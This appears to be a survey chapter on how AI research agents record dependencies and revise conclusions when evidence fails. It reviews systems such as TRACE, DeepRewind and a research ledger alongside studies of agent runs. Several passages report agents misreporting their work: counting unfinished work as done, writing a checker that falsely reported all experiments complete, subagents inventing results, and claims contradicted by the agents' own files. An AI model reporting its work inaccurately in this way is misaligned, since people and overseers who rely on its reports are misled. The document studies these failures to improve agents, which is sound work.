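Another option is to look for dependencies only when new information arrives. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that leaves a team project and returns after its teammates have changed it. One step scans the later events and pairs any that might undermine one of the agent's old records with that record. A verifier then reads the original text of each pair and decides whether the agent can still act on the record.

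Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on the 200 propagated conflicts in STALE. With Qwen3.5-122B, TRACE answered 52.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for the best other policy in the main comparison. Without its search for indirect conflicts, TRACE fell to 26.5%. The search showed a much clearer benefit than PACMI's propagation did, perhaps because the histories in STALE are far too long for the model to process at once.

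The scan proposed 5,610 possible conflicts, and the verifier accepted 385. Xiong and colleagues do not measure how many real conflicts the two steps missed. The 385 may not all be real, either. Each scenario has one planned conflict, so at least 185 of them must either repeat a planned conflict or concern something else.

In one reported miss, a user who had preferred familiar, predictable outings later talked about exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. TRACE retrieved both remarks but did not confirm a conflict, and the agent kept recommending repeat visits.

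On a subset of 60 scenarios, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, but it used about 2 million tokens per scenario, compared with TRACE's 500,000. Reviewing old records whenever new information comes in uses more tokens than reviewing them when the agent returns.

STALE scores also depend heavily on how a system receives the history. In Xiong and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% on the propagated conflicts without TRACE and 88.8% with it. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on such conflicts in the original test. The gap does not show which model is better, because Xiong and colleagues gave Flash retrieved parts of the history and used a different judge. But it suggests that 55.2% is a poor guide to what a well-organised agent could do.

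In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues checked for both kinds of error. In half the episodes, the agent's old answer was still right and its teammates argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the team had moved on to a new question, so the old answer no longer applied. Across three models, TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid answers and excluded 98% to 99% of the invalid ones. However, recognizing that an answer belongs to a different question is easier than recognizing that it rests on a failed assumption.

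### Grounded Continuation, and what follows once the links exist

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a conventional program. The model, GPT-4o, labels each turn of a conversation with one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, supporting or revising. The program uses these labels to maintain a map of what each claim depends on. When someone withdraws a premise, the program uses the map to find every claim that depends on it.

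To test retraction, the researchers made 64 scenarios from the RECON case files and supplied the correct links. Searching one step from the withdrawn premise found exactly the right list of affected conclusions in 13 scenarios, and following the whole chain found it in all 64. The second result was close to guaranteed, since the paper proves that the full search returns every recorded dependent and nothing else.

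GPT-4o also got all 64 right on the same task when it received the relevant chain of links as text. With the full map of about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and listed one conclusion too many in each of the other three. So even an old model can list the dependent conclusions once someone has written the links down, and a research agent's difficulties probably have another cause.

Building the map is one such difficulty. On ReviseQA, which states its edits plainly, GPT-4o missed only 6 of 4,361 relevant premise removals. In a more natural test, an invented conversation in which three engineers debug a failing system, GPT-4o labeled about half of the turns entirely correctly, even with the most helpful prompt. It did not have to find the links in the RECON files, so He and colleagues do not report how many it would have missed there.

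Another difficulty is reasoning from the premises that remain. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o alone answered correctly after each of the seven edits in 16.1% of the problems. This rose to 34.8% when the verifier selected the premises that still held and were relevant to the conclusion, so the model still made at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of the problems.

### Conclusions with a second source of support

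Unlike the 1979 truth-maintenance system, PACMI, Tether and Grounded Continuation cannot store separate justifications for the same conclusion. Storing them allowed the 1979 system to keep C2 (the finding that catalyst Y degrades) based on the microscope images alone.

Tether withdraws a verdict if anything it depends on has failed. That is correct in FALLOUT, where an item needs all its parts, but Tether would be wrong to withdraw its verdict on C2. PACMI would mark C2 as needing verification, however good the images were. The verifier of He and colleagues accepts a claim only if everything the claim depends on still holds, so it would reject C2 unless the map included C2 twice, once for each kind of evidence.

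Treating C2 as unsettled may be an acceptable first step for a cautious agent, because it only prompts the agent to check C2 again. But each unnecessary check takes time, and in a laboratory it may also use up material. CUPMem and TRACE let a language model read the evidence and decide, so they could in principle keep C2, but STALE does not test whether they do.

### Facts that changed and facts that were never true

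In most of these tests, the outdated record was once correct. The user once cycled to work, and the library once passed. By contrast, the thermocouple may have read 40 degrees high from the first day, so the agent's belief about the temperature may never have been true. This difference affects what a memory system should do with the old record.

When a fact changes, conclusions about the earlier period usually remain true. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, Sydney is still the right answer to where they lived before. PACMI keeps superseded records partly for this reason. A method in the same test that rewrote old memories answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. But when an assumption was false all along, the answers about the past are wrong too. Suppose an agent relied on such an assumption to infer from a reading that a reactor was at 300 degrees on day three.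 The agent should keep the reading, which it can correct later, but not the inferred temperature.

Recency is also a less useful guide here than for a changed fact, where the newest record is usually the best one. After a calibration failure, yesterday's conclusions are as doubtful as those from two weeks ago, and C4, the fitted model, may be the agent's newest and most detailed record. If the thermocouple drifted, the agent has to work out when the error became large enough to matter, which may be long before the agent noticed it.

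PACMI's software includes a separate state for records that new evidence contradicts, and another that removes conclusions derived from them from retrieval. These states are closer to what is needed when an assumption turns out to be false, but the 100 cases never use them. FALLOUT includes failures that could have been there from the start, such as a faulty batch of material. But the agent only has to decide whether to publish something now, and the right answer is the same whether the fault is new or old.

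Research also differs in where the links come from. A model can use common sense to infer after the fact that a broken leg interferes with cycling, and CUPMem and TRACE rely on this kind of inference. But a model can't use common sense to work out that the numbers in C4 came from runs that used one particular thermocouple. That link is found only in the project's history, which favours recording it early, as Tether does.

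## Observations of research agents at work

In memory benchmarks, researchers plant a conflict in a long history and then ask about it. Other researchers have studied agents as they do research, where conflicts come from the agents' own results and nobody points them out. These studies rarely cover cases where an assumption fails after an agent has built on it, but they do show whether agents notice contrary evidence, trace it to earlier work and re-evaluate their conclusions.

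### Revision within a single run

Ríos-García and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure, while in others it had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contained or how resistors in a circuit were connected. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. One had the model write its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, and the other used the structured tool requests built into the model's interface.

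To study the reasoning, the researchers turned a sample of traces (step-by-step logs) into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. It then linked related steps, such as evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the graphs for particular patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
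| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures are shares of traces, not of evidence, so they don't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. Some traces may have given the agent no reason to change its mind, for instance when a simulation worked as planned. Unused evidence was most common in the procedural tasks (82% of traces), where agents performed best, so leaving evidence unused is not always a mistake. But the rate was still 60% in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

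The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, the model agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. However, the graphs capture only what the agent wrote down, and an agent can use a result without mentioning it.

The evidence was already in the conversation, so the study mainly shows a failure to re-evaluate. All three models are now more than a year old.

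### The effect of scaffolds and worked examples

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much the scaffold mattered. They first gave each model a set of questions about each domain and estimated its ability with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers then used these abilities to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation they could explain, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

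The evidence is limited for the study's conclusion that better scaffolds cannot repair the agents' reasoning. The analysis predicts whether agents succeed at the task, not whether they revise their beliefs. Both scaffolds were simple loops around a conversation history, so we cannot infer from the 1.5% figure what a scaffold that recorded dependencies would do.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted part of an earlier run into the history of a new one, replaying the tool calls so that the agent started from a matching state. In the procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run.

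### Contradictions in the agent's own files

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which examined eight systems on 100 research tasks, found that the evidence against most faulty claims was already in the agent's own run directory. The agent had produced both the claim and the file that contradicted it but never compared them. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, and the paper predicts that stronger models are unlikely to remove them.

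Newer results suggest this was too pessimistic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open problems, nearly all from current or former scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent received a published paper with its code and data, and had to carry out a follow-up study that one of the paper's authors had proposed. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each model wrote had certain faults, and how many passed every integrity check.

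| Model | Numbers contradict the records | Paper and code disagree | Unfinished work reported as done | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Three models with downloadable weights did about as badly as the first three in the table. GPT-6 Astra also served as the judge, so it may have graded its own papers leniently, but that would not explain why Claude Opus 5.5, from a different developer, did so much better than Opus 5. The best recent models contradict their own records much less often, but none of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set.

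Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' logs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the first, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this report in later reviews.

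The agent wrongly assumed that the checker covered the whole plan, and every later judgement that the work was complete depended on that assumption. It missed the error because it compared the results with the launcher's list and never with the original plan.

### Explanations that the data contradict

An agent can reach a correct result but explain it incorrectly. In *Position*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is the fraction of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

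Claude Opus 4.6 did not settle on this measure in any of five open-ended runs. In three of them, it calculated a similar fraction using a time window whose length varied from event to event. At 10 metres this fraction was higher for electrons, and the agent concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. When Eulig recalculated the fraction on the same data with a fixed one-nanosecond window, it was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The difference the agent had seen came from the number of photons. Electrons produced far more of them, and a few late arrivals lengthened the window.

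Agents defended a workable result with an explanation that their own data contradicted in 4 of 20 runs with Claude and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The abstract of *Position* on the conference's page gives 4 of 8 for Gemini. The full paper puts another Gemini run in a separate category because its result failed as well as its explanation.

These are mostly failures to notice. Four of the seven were easier to avoid because the contrary figures were already in the agent's tables. In the three runs with the stretching window, the agent would have needed another calculation to find the conflict. Eulig proposes turning each explanation into a prediction about a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then comparing the prediction with data. This check exposes the conflict in the first four runs, and recalculating the better measure exposes it in the other three. Eulig designed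 both checks after classifying the runs, so they still need testing on new runs.

### Errors that last for most of a run

The same problem appears in agents that do other kinds of work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were trying to answer general questions. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically took another two-thirds of the run to become visible.

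In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the faulty information or plan.

The figures exclude runs in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed, so they understate how often agents recover. Wang and colleagues judged that returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

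### Noticing without changing the answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, separated noticing from re-evaluating by editing the data. For each of 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in individual cells, they prepared files in which the evidence for the answer was intact, missing or reversed. They then ran the same agent from scratch on each version.

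In one case, the gene PECAM1 was deleted from the data and the agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset, then chose it anyway because it was "the only option left".

Agents using Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter score, which required an agent to answer correctly with the original data, change or qualify its answer when the evidence was missing, and follow the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents met all three conditions only 41% of the time.

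An agent could reasonably keep the answer PECAM1 based on general knowledge, because the gene is a well-known marker of these cells, but it would be wrong to present the answer as a finding from this dataset. Keeping an answer is harder to excuse when the evidence has been reversed. On ten questions about genes, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when the researchers hid the gene names. This suggests that the agents could read the data correctly but were also influenced by what they already believed about the genes.

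This is the clearest evidence that agents can notice a problem and still fail to re-evaluate. It is an indirect test of whether agents reopen conclusions, because each run started afresh and the agent had no earlier finding of its own to withdraw. In a real project, an agent might hold on to the old answer even more firmly if its own notes also supported it.

### Small-scale decisions at a larger scale

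Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent spend about ten weeks improving an image-recognition network, long enough to show whether it would go back to decisions it had made weeks earlier. It ran roughly 100 experiments, each of which changed one thing. If accuracy improved, the agent kept the change and built on it. Otherwise it undid the change, recorded the result in its log and moved on.

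The project began with a network of 5.8 million parameters and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. It then moved to 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Three training decisions turned out to be wrong at the larger scale.

| Training technique | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | Turning it off gained 0.68 points | Turning it on gained 0.77 points |
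| Label smoothing (training the network to be slightly less certain) | Turning it off gained 0.13 points | Turning it on gained 0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skipping random parts of the network during training) | Removing it gained 0.46 points | Removing it lost 0.60 points |

According to Safdar and Saadeldin, the agent silently carried its small-scale settings into the larger project and then needed several experiments to correct them. It rechecked the settings only because the research team told it to re-tune its training at the new scale.

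This is a failure to trace, because the agent knew that the dataset and the network had changed but did not work out which earlier decisions depended on them. Each decision rested on an unwritten assumption that what worked on CIFAR-10 would work elsewhere. The decisions were still correct for the original project, so the agent needed to limit them to that project, not discard them.

Safdar and Saadeldin therefore propose labelling every accepted finding with the conditions the agent tested it under, such as the dataset, network size and length of training. When any of these changes, the system would automatically schedule retests of the most important findings. They have not tried this yet. Rejected changes would need the same labels, because a change that failed in one version of the network might help in a later one. Under the keep-or-discard rule, the agent never went back to build on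 a version it had discarded.

The evidence comes from one agent on one project, and the phases also differed in how the agent trained and tested the network. Some of the effects are small. A change of 0.13 points is 13 images in a test set of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The effects of mixup are larger and more convincing.

### Rejected ideas that stay rejected

An agent can also reject a promising idea on weak evidence and never return to it. This happened in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The unpublished paper's researchers then reviewed both attempts and rejected them.

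One agent had to design a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model for analysing tables was meant to handle. Within 14 hours, it had rejected all six approaches it considered, after small tests on mostly artificial data. It spent the roughly 110 hours it had left on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work.

Automated reviewers repeatedly criticised this conclusion. The agent wrote in its own final review that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", meaning that the tests were too weak to rule the approaches out. This undermines the six rejections in much the same way as the bad thermocouple undermines the rejection of catalyst Z. The agent should have considered retesting some of the approaches, but instead it narrowed its claims and added caveats.

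The agent had identified what was wrong with its evidence and which conclusions relied on it, so its failure was in re-evaluating those conclusions. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had no answer. The researchers repeated this project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. That agent made better use of real data but showed most of the same weaknesses.

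Lee and colleagues found insufficient backtracking in 34 of the 64 logs they read. In one log, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the standard one when fitted to 80% of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed another target and performed worse on all three new materials. The agent then wrote the paper and reported these shortcomings.

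Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped before meeting the scientist's goal. But the agent re-evaluated its method and described the results honestly, so this is a lack of persistence more than a stale conclusion. The 34 cases should therefore not all be counted as refusals to change a belief.

### Updating probabilities correctly

These failures could arise because language models are bad at calculating how much evidence should change a belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this in an artificial research task called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight invented classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and assigns a probability to each class. A program calculates the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule:

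pₖ(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) × p(y₁ | θ, ξ₁) × … × p(yₖ | θ, ξₖ)

Here θ is a class, p₀ is its starting probability, and p(y₁ | θ, ξ₁) is the probability that experiment ξ₁ gives result y₁ if θ is the true class. The researchers measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(θ) log(p(θ)/q(θ)), where p is the correct distribution and q is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two match and large when the model assigns almost no probability to a class that the evidence still supports.

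Five models that answered without writing out any reasoning soon diverged from the correct probabilities. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When newer models wrote out their reasoning, they came close to the correct answer in the simpler version of the task, and Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the Bayesian program.

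In the harder version, no simple formula gives the probabilities, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it sometimes made up the output. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program.

An agent can also use Bayes' rule to withdraw a result. Suppose two catalysts, X and Z, are equally likely at first to be the better one, and three independent experiments favour X by 4 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. The combined odds are 24 to 1 in favour of X. If the first experiment turns out to be worthless, the agent divides out its factor of 4 and the odds fall to 6 to 1. If a faulty instrument affected all three experiments, the agent has to recalculate each factor.

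Filbry and colleagues did not test how a model responds when an assumption is withdrawn. Each time the model had to update, they gave it a correct description of the world and every result so far, so it did not have to notice a fault or trace its effects. Their results suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle for a reasoning model that can use code. Research agents more often fail because they never start the calculation or because they omit relevant evidence.

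### When agents did correct themselves

Agents sometimes give up a false assumption readily. In five of Eulig's runs, the instructions falsely stated that electrons produce a higher fraction of early photons, and the agent rejected this in all five after examining its own data. But the task had told it to calculate that fraction, so it didn't have to decide what to check, and it had not yet concluded anything that depended on the statement. In one of these runs, the agent then defended a different measure by claiming that muon arrival times spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure was 6.7.

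The case studies of open-ended research include corrections made later in a project. After a poor review, one agent ran stronger experiments, including a comparison of its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent kept the negative result.

When the agent working on the detector repeated its work on a second model, the results seemed to reverse its main finding. It checked the statistics before deciding whether to change its conclusion, and found a mistake in them. In the same two projects, subagents (helpers that the main agent assigns tasks to) invented or misreported results five times. The main agent caught every case, but the researchers had specifically instructed it to check its helpers' work.

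Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also returned to some rejected ideas. After the move to a larger scale, it retested strong forms of data augmentation, which alters training images to create more variety. These had failed before but helped at the larger scale. The agent also tested one change to the network's attention mechanism in two versions of the network and rejected it both times. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this willingness to retest mainly to the language model itself. That is hard to establish for the training settings, since the team had told the agent to re-tune them.

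Outside prompts contributed to many of these corrections. For example, a human suggested a calibration offset to the agent studying diamond defects. Most of the corrections also concerned a recent result or a paper the agent was still writing. They show that agents can re-evaluate a conclusion once something directs them to it, but they are weaker evidence that agents will find old conclusions that need rechecking.

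Agents working on mathematics have more frequent reasons to check themselves. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol work without human help for about nine and a half hours on how many attention heads (a basic component of language models) a given calculation requires. It kept a register of 13 families of approaches and tested proposed results on small examples. When it found a counterexample, it marked the approach as blocked, which kept several plausible but false generalisations out of its answer.

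The agent also repeated one incorrect explanation before correcting it, and removed a bound it had proposed after finding that an existing bound was stronger. Viswanathan and colleagues cite these episodes as wasted effort, but in both cases the agent withdrew its own claim without human prompting. During the search, it relied on its own calculations and a written record of which approaches had failed and why. The proof checker Lean was used only later.

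## Research agents that record what depends on what

Most of the agents in these observations kept logs or notes, but few recorded which conclusions depended on which evidence. In 2026, several groups built research agents, or additions to them, that store this information. The designs differ in what the agent must record and in what happens when a recorded item fails.

### A registry of hypotheses

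*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that an agent uses to propose, test and judge its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a registry entry with its wording, the hypotheses it grew out of, its current status and the probability the agent gives it. The agent can add to an entry's history but cannot overwrite it.

The agent can change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must first certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. Hypotheses that it can't test any further become dormant. In one run, the agent proposed a hypothesis with a probability of 0.35, attached evidence that lowered the probability to 0.16, and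 could then mark the hypothesis as refuted.

The test questions were about which crystal structures a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favours, and why. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with a planning agent that used the same language model, GPT-5.5, and the same calculation tools, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. It may still have revised its beliefs, because updates were counted differently for the two agents. With the protocol, attaching evidence that moved a probability automatically counted as an update, whereas the planning agent's updates counted only if another model recognised them in its written reasoning.

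A registry's usefulness also depends on how well the agent uses it. GPT-5.5 either reached a verdict on each hypothesis or shelved it. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached any results to the hypotheses.

The registry stores each hypothesis's parents, so an agent could use it to find what to reopen when a parent fails. But Takahara and Mizoguchi describe no rule for doing this. Supported, refuted and dormant are final states, and refuting a parent doesn't change its children's probabilities, because only newly attached evidence can change them.

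That is often the right outcome. An agent may refine a hypothesis because the original failed. In one run, the agent refuted an explanation based on the atoms' electronic states, proposed a refined version at 0.58, and then refuted that too on separate evidence.

It is riskier for hypotheses that the agent forms by merging earlier ones. In the same run, two tests raised the probability of another hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83, and the agent then merged it into what became its final rule, which it held at 0.96. If those two tests turned out to be faulty, the final rule would need to be rechecked, but nothing in the protocol would prompt the agent to do so. Merged hypotheses started with an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support, and no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was ever overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that this may be because the agent judged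 these hypotheses well or because it tested them too gently.

### Deciding whether a conclusion is safe to build on

*DeepRewind* also intervenes before an agent accepts a conclusion. It works with agents that research questions on the web, and maintains a typed graph of their sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, plans and draft passages. The links have types too, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". When the agent is about to accept a conclusion and build on it, the system estimates how hard that commitment would be to undo. It averages three quantities between 0 and 1:

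IRR = (κ + λ + γ) / 3

Here κ is how far the commitment narrows the competing hypotheses, λ is how much contrary information it pushes aside, and γ is how much work the agent would have to redo if the commitment were wrong. A fourth quantity, TC, is the chance that later steps will expose a mistake. In the simpler of two decision rules, the agent commits only if IRR × (1 − TC) is below 0.35.

Suppose the catalyst agent is about to accept C1, the claim that catalyst X is best at 300 degrees, with κ = 0.8, λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6. IRR is then 0.6. If the agent plans to calibrate its thermocouple soon, TC might be 0.5, which gives 0.30, and the agent can go ahead. If nothing in its plan is likely to reveal an error, TC might be 0.2, which gives 0.48, and it has to wait.

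The system stores a trigger with each commitment it accepts. The trigger sets how reliable new evidence must be, and how strongly it must contradict the commitment, to overturn it. If such evidence arrives and the claim's probability falls far enough, a program withdraws the commitment and marks the plans and drafts that relied on it as stale or retracted, but keeps findings that have other support. This rollback requires no further calls to a language model.

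The table shows how often later evidence invalidated commitments that agents using GPT-4o had accepted. The agents started from a given proposition, or from the most or least plausible of five competing beliefs.

| Starting belief | Ordinary agent | With DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| Given proposition | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| Most plausible alternative | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| Least plausible alternative | 46.4% | 20.2% |

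Over the three conditions, the rate fell by 59%. The finished reports also improved slightly, containing 3.6 percentage points more of the target findings across four language models and two benchmarks.

These figures mainly show that agents committed to fewer wrong conclusions. They do not show whether the rollback withdrew the right items, because nobody compared the graph with a correct one. *DeepRewind* acknowledges that a language model builds the graph and may miss dependencies, and that the benchmarks provide no correct values for the predicted changes.

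The trigger could also miss a case like the thermocouple. It responds to evidence against a commitment, but a calibration report only undercuts the reasons for preferring X. The agent would probably have to register the thermocouple's accuracy as a separate commitment with its own trigger before the rollback could start from it.

### Sufficient sets and required premises

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of what such a record should contain. Its Transactional Research Ledger is a conventional program that stores an agent's runs, evidence, claims, decisions and the statements in its draft paper. When evidence fails, the program computes the consequences on a private copy of the records, checks that everything is consistent, and saves either all the changes or none. It also blocks the export of any paper containing a statement whose claim has lost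 its support.

A claim c counts as live, meaning that its recorded support is intact, under this condition:

Live(c) ⇔ [∃S ∈ 𝒮(c) : ∀e ∈ S, live(e)] ∧ [∀e ∈ R(c) ∪ D(c) : live(e)]

𝒮(c) is a collection of sufficient sets, which are groups of evidence records. The claim needs only one complete set to support it. R(c) contains required premises, which the claim needs whichever set supports it. D(c) contains other dependencies, such as software versions, that are not evidence for the claim but are a reason to re-examine it if they fail. A piece of evidence is live if the agent has not rejected or replaced it, its run is still valid, and everything it was derived from is live.

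A claim becomes stale when it loses its support. Kumar and colleagues present this logic as a restricted form of truth maintenance, and a sufficient set does the same job as a set of assumptions in de Kleer's system.

C2, the claim that catalyst Y degrades with use, has two sufficient sets. One contains the temperatures of the runs and the measurements of Y's output, which support C2 only when combined. The other contains the microscope images. C2 also requires the premise that the sample was catalyst Y, because if the vial was mislabelled, neither the runs nor the images are evidence about Y.

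In an annotation guide, Kumar and colleagues suggest recording instrument calibration in D(c). That works for C1, which has no support without the temperatures. But if the agent lists the thermocouple's calibration in D(c) for C2, the formula makes C2 stale as soon as the calibration fails, even though the images are still good. The agent should instead record that the run temperatures were derived from the calibration. Then, when the calibration fails, the temperatures stop being live and the first sufficient set fails, but the second still supports C2.

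When the records contain the same derivation, C1 and the temperature model C4 become stale, while C3, which concerns the purity of the raw material, is unaffected. If the agent recorded its rejection of catalyst Z as a decision citing those temperatures, the ledger marks that decision for review.

However, the ledger can't link a claim to another claim or to a decision. C1 depends partly on the rejection of Z, so the agent has to list the run with Z among the evidence for C1. In a project that builds conclusions on earlier conclusions for months, the agent would have to keep copying evidence forward like this, and it could leave something out each time.

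"Verified" also has a narrow meaning in the ledger. The program can check that the files are unchanged, the run finished, and the reported number can be reproduced from the saved data. Data from a thermocouple that reads 40 degrees high would pass all three checks.

### How much protection is lost when links are missing

Kumar and colleagues generated 300 artificial projects and withdrew evidence from them. These withdrawals affected something downstream in 815 cases. When the records were perfect, the ledger invalidated exactly the right claims in all 815.

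For comparison, they tested a version that recorded each piece of evidence as a separate support, so a claim that needed both E1 and E2 was kept as long as either one held. This version found only 20.5% of the claims that should have been withdrawn. Another method, which withdraws everything downstream of a failure, found all of them but also withdrew 30.3% of the sound claims that had an alternative set of evidence.

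The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. The same researchers wrote the rules, the artificial projects and the correct answers. Their next experiment damages the records, so it is a better guide to what would happen in practice. The table shows how many of the invalid statements in the draft papers the ledger then failed to block.

| Damage to the records | Invalid statements let through |
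|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | 24.2% |
| 20% of links missing | 42.2% |
| 50% of links missing | 80.9% |
| Half of joint requirements flattened | 45.4% |
| All joint requirements flattened | 57.1% |
| 10% false support links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false support links added | 61.2% |

Flattening means recording "needs both E1 and E2" as two separate supports.

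A few missing links do so much damage because one omission can disconnect a claim from the evidence that failed. Suppose a conclusion depends on an assumption through a chain of four links, and the agent has a 95% chance of recording each one. It then records the full chain only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, and a chain of ten links only 60% of the time. The exact rates in the table depend on how Kumar and colleagues built their artificial projects, but any long chain has this weakness.

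Recording more links does not always help, because a false support link can be as harmful as a missing one. A false link makes a claim appear to have other support, so the agent keeps the claim after its real evidence is gone. An agent that lists everything vaguely relevant as a reason for its conclusion would make its records less reliable.

Nobody has measured how accurately real research agents record these links. The closest evidence comes from the memory system Tether, whose language model missed far more links when they came up in a different session from the verdict.

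### Thirteen real corrections

Kumar and colleagues also used real corrections to scientific software. They collected 13 from nine projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and several tools for analysing biological data, and rebuilt the part of the code that each one changed. One correction in squidpy, a tool for spatial data in biology, lowered a p-value from 0.0444 to 0.0209. Another, in TabPFN, a model for analysing tables, lowered the predicted probability of a category from 0.70 to 0.21.

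In each of the 13 cases, the researchers ran the old code, registered its output as evidence for a claim, and then replaced that output with the corrected code's. Every claim lost its support when they replaced the old result and regained it once the new one was in place. Each time, the ledger also flagged the corresponding sentence in the draft paper until it pointed to the new result. The median time to invalidate a claim was about 10 milliseconds.

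These cases show that the ledger can handle real corrections, but they don't show that agents record dependencies well. The developers wrote the links, and a fixed program took the place of the research agent. The ledger also didn't check whether a corrected number still supported the claim. Each claim became "supported" again because the developers attached the new result to it. A fall from 0.70 to 0.21 could easily reverse a conclusion, whereas both squidpy p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

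Kumar and colleagues have planned the missing experiment but not run it. It would follow at least 60 corrections from at least 15 software projects, and real agents would produce the original conclusions. Two people who had not seen the agent's records would independently mark which conclusions each correction affected. If they often disagreed, the categories would need work, because we could hardly expect an agent to distinguish a required premise from a member of a sufficient set if experts cannot.

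Computing time is a smaller problem. In an archive with 100,000 claims, each with its own evidence and decision records, finding the consequences of one failure took about 0.2 seconds. A complete revision took 65 seconds, mostly because the program rewrote and rechecked the whole archive.

### Why the agent cannot see what it left out

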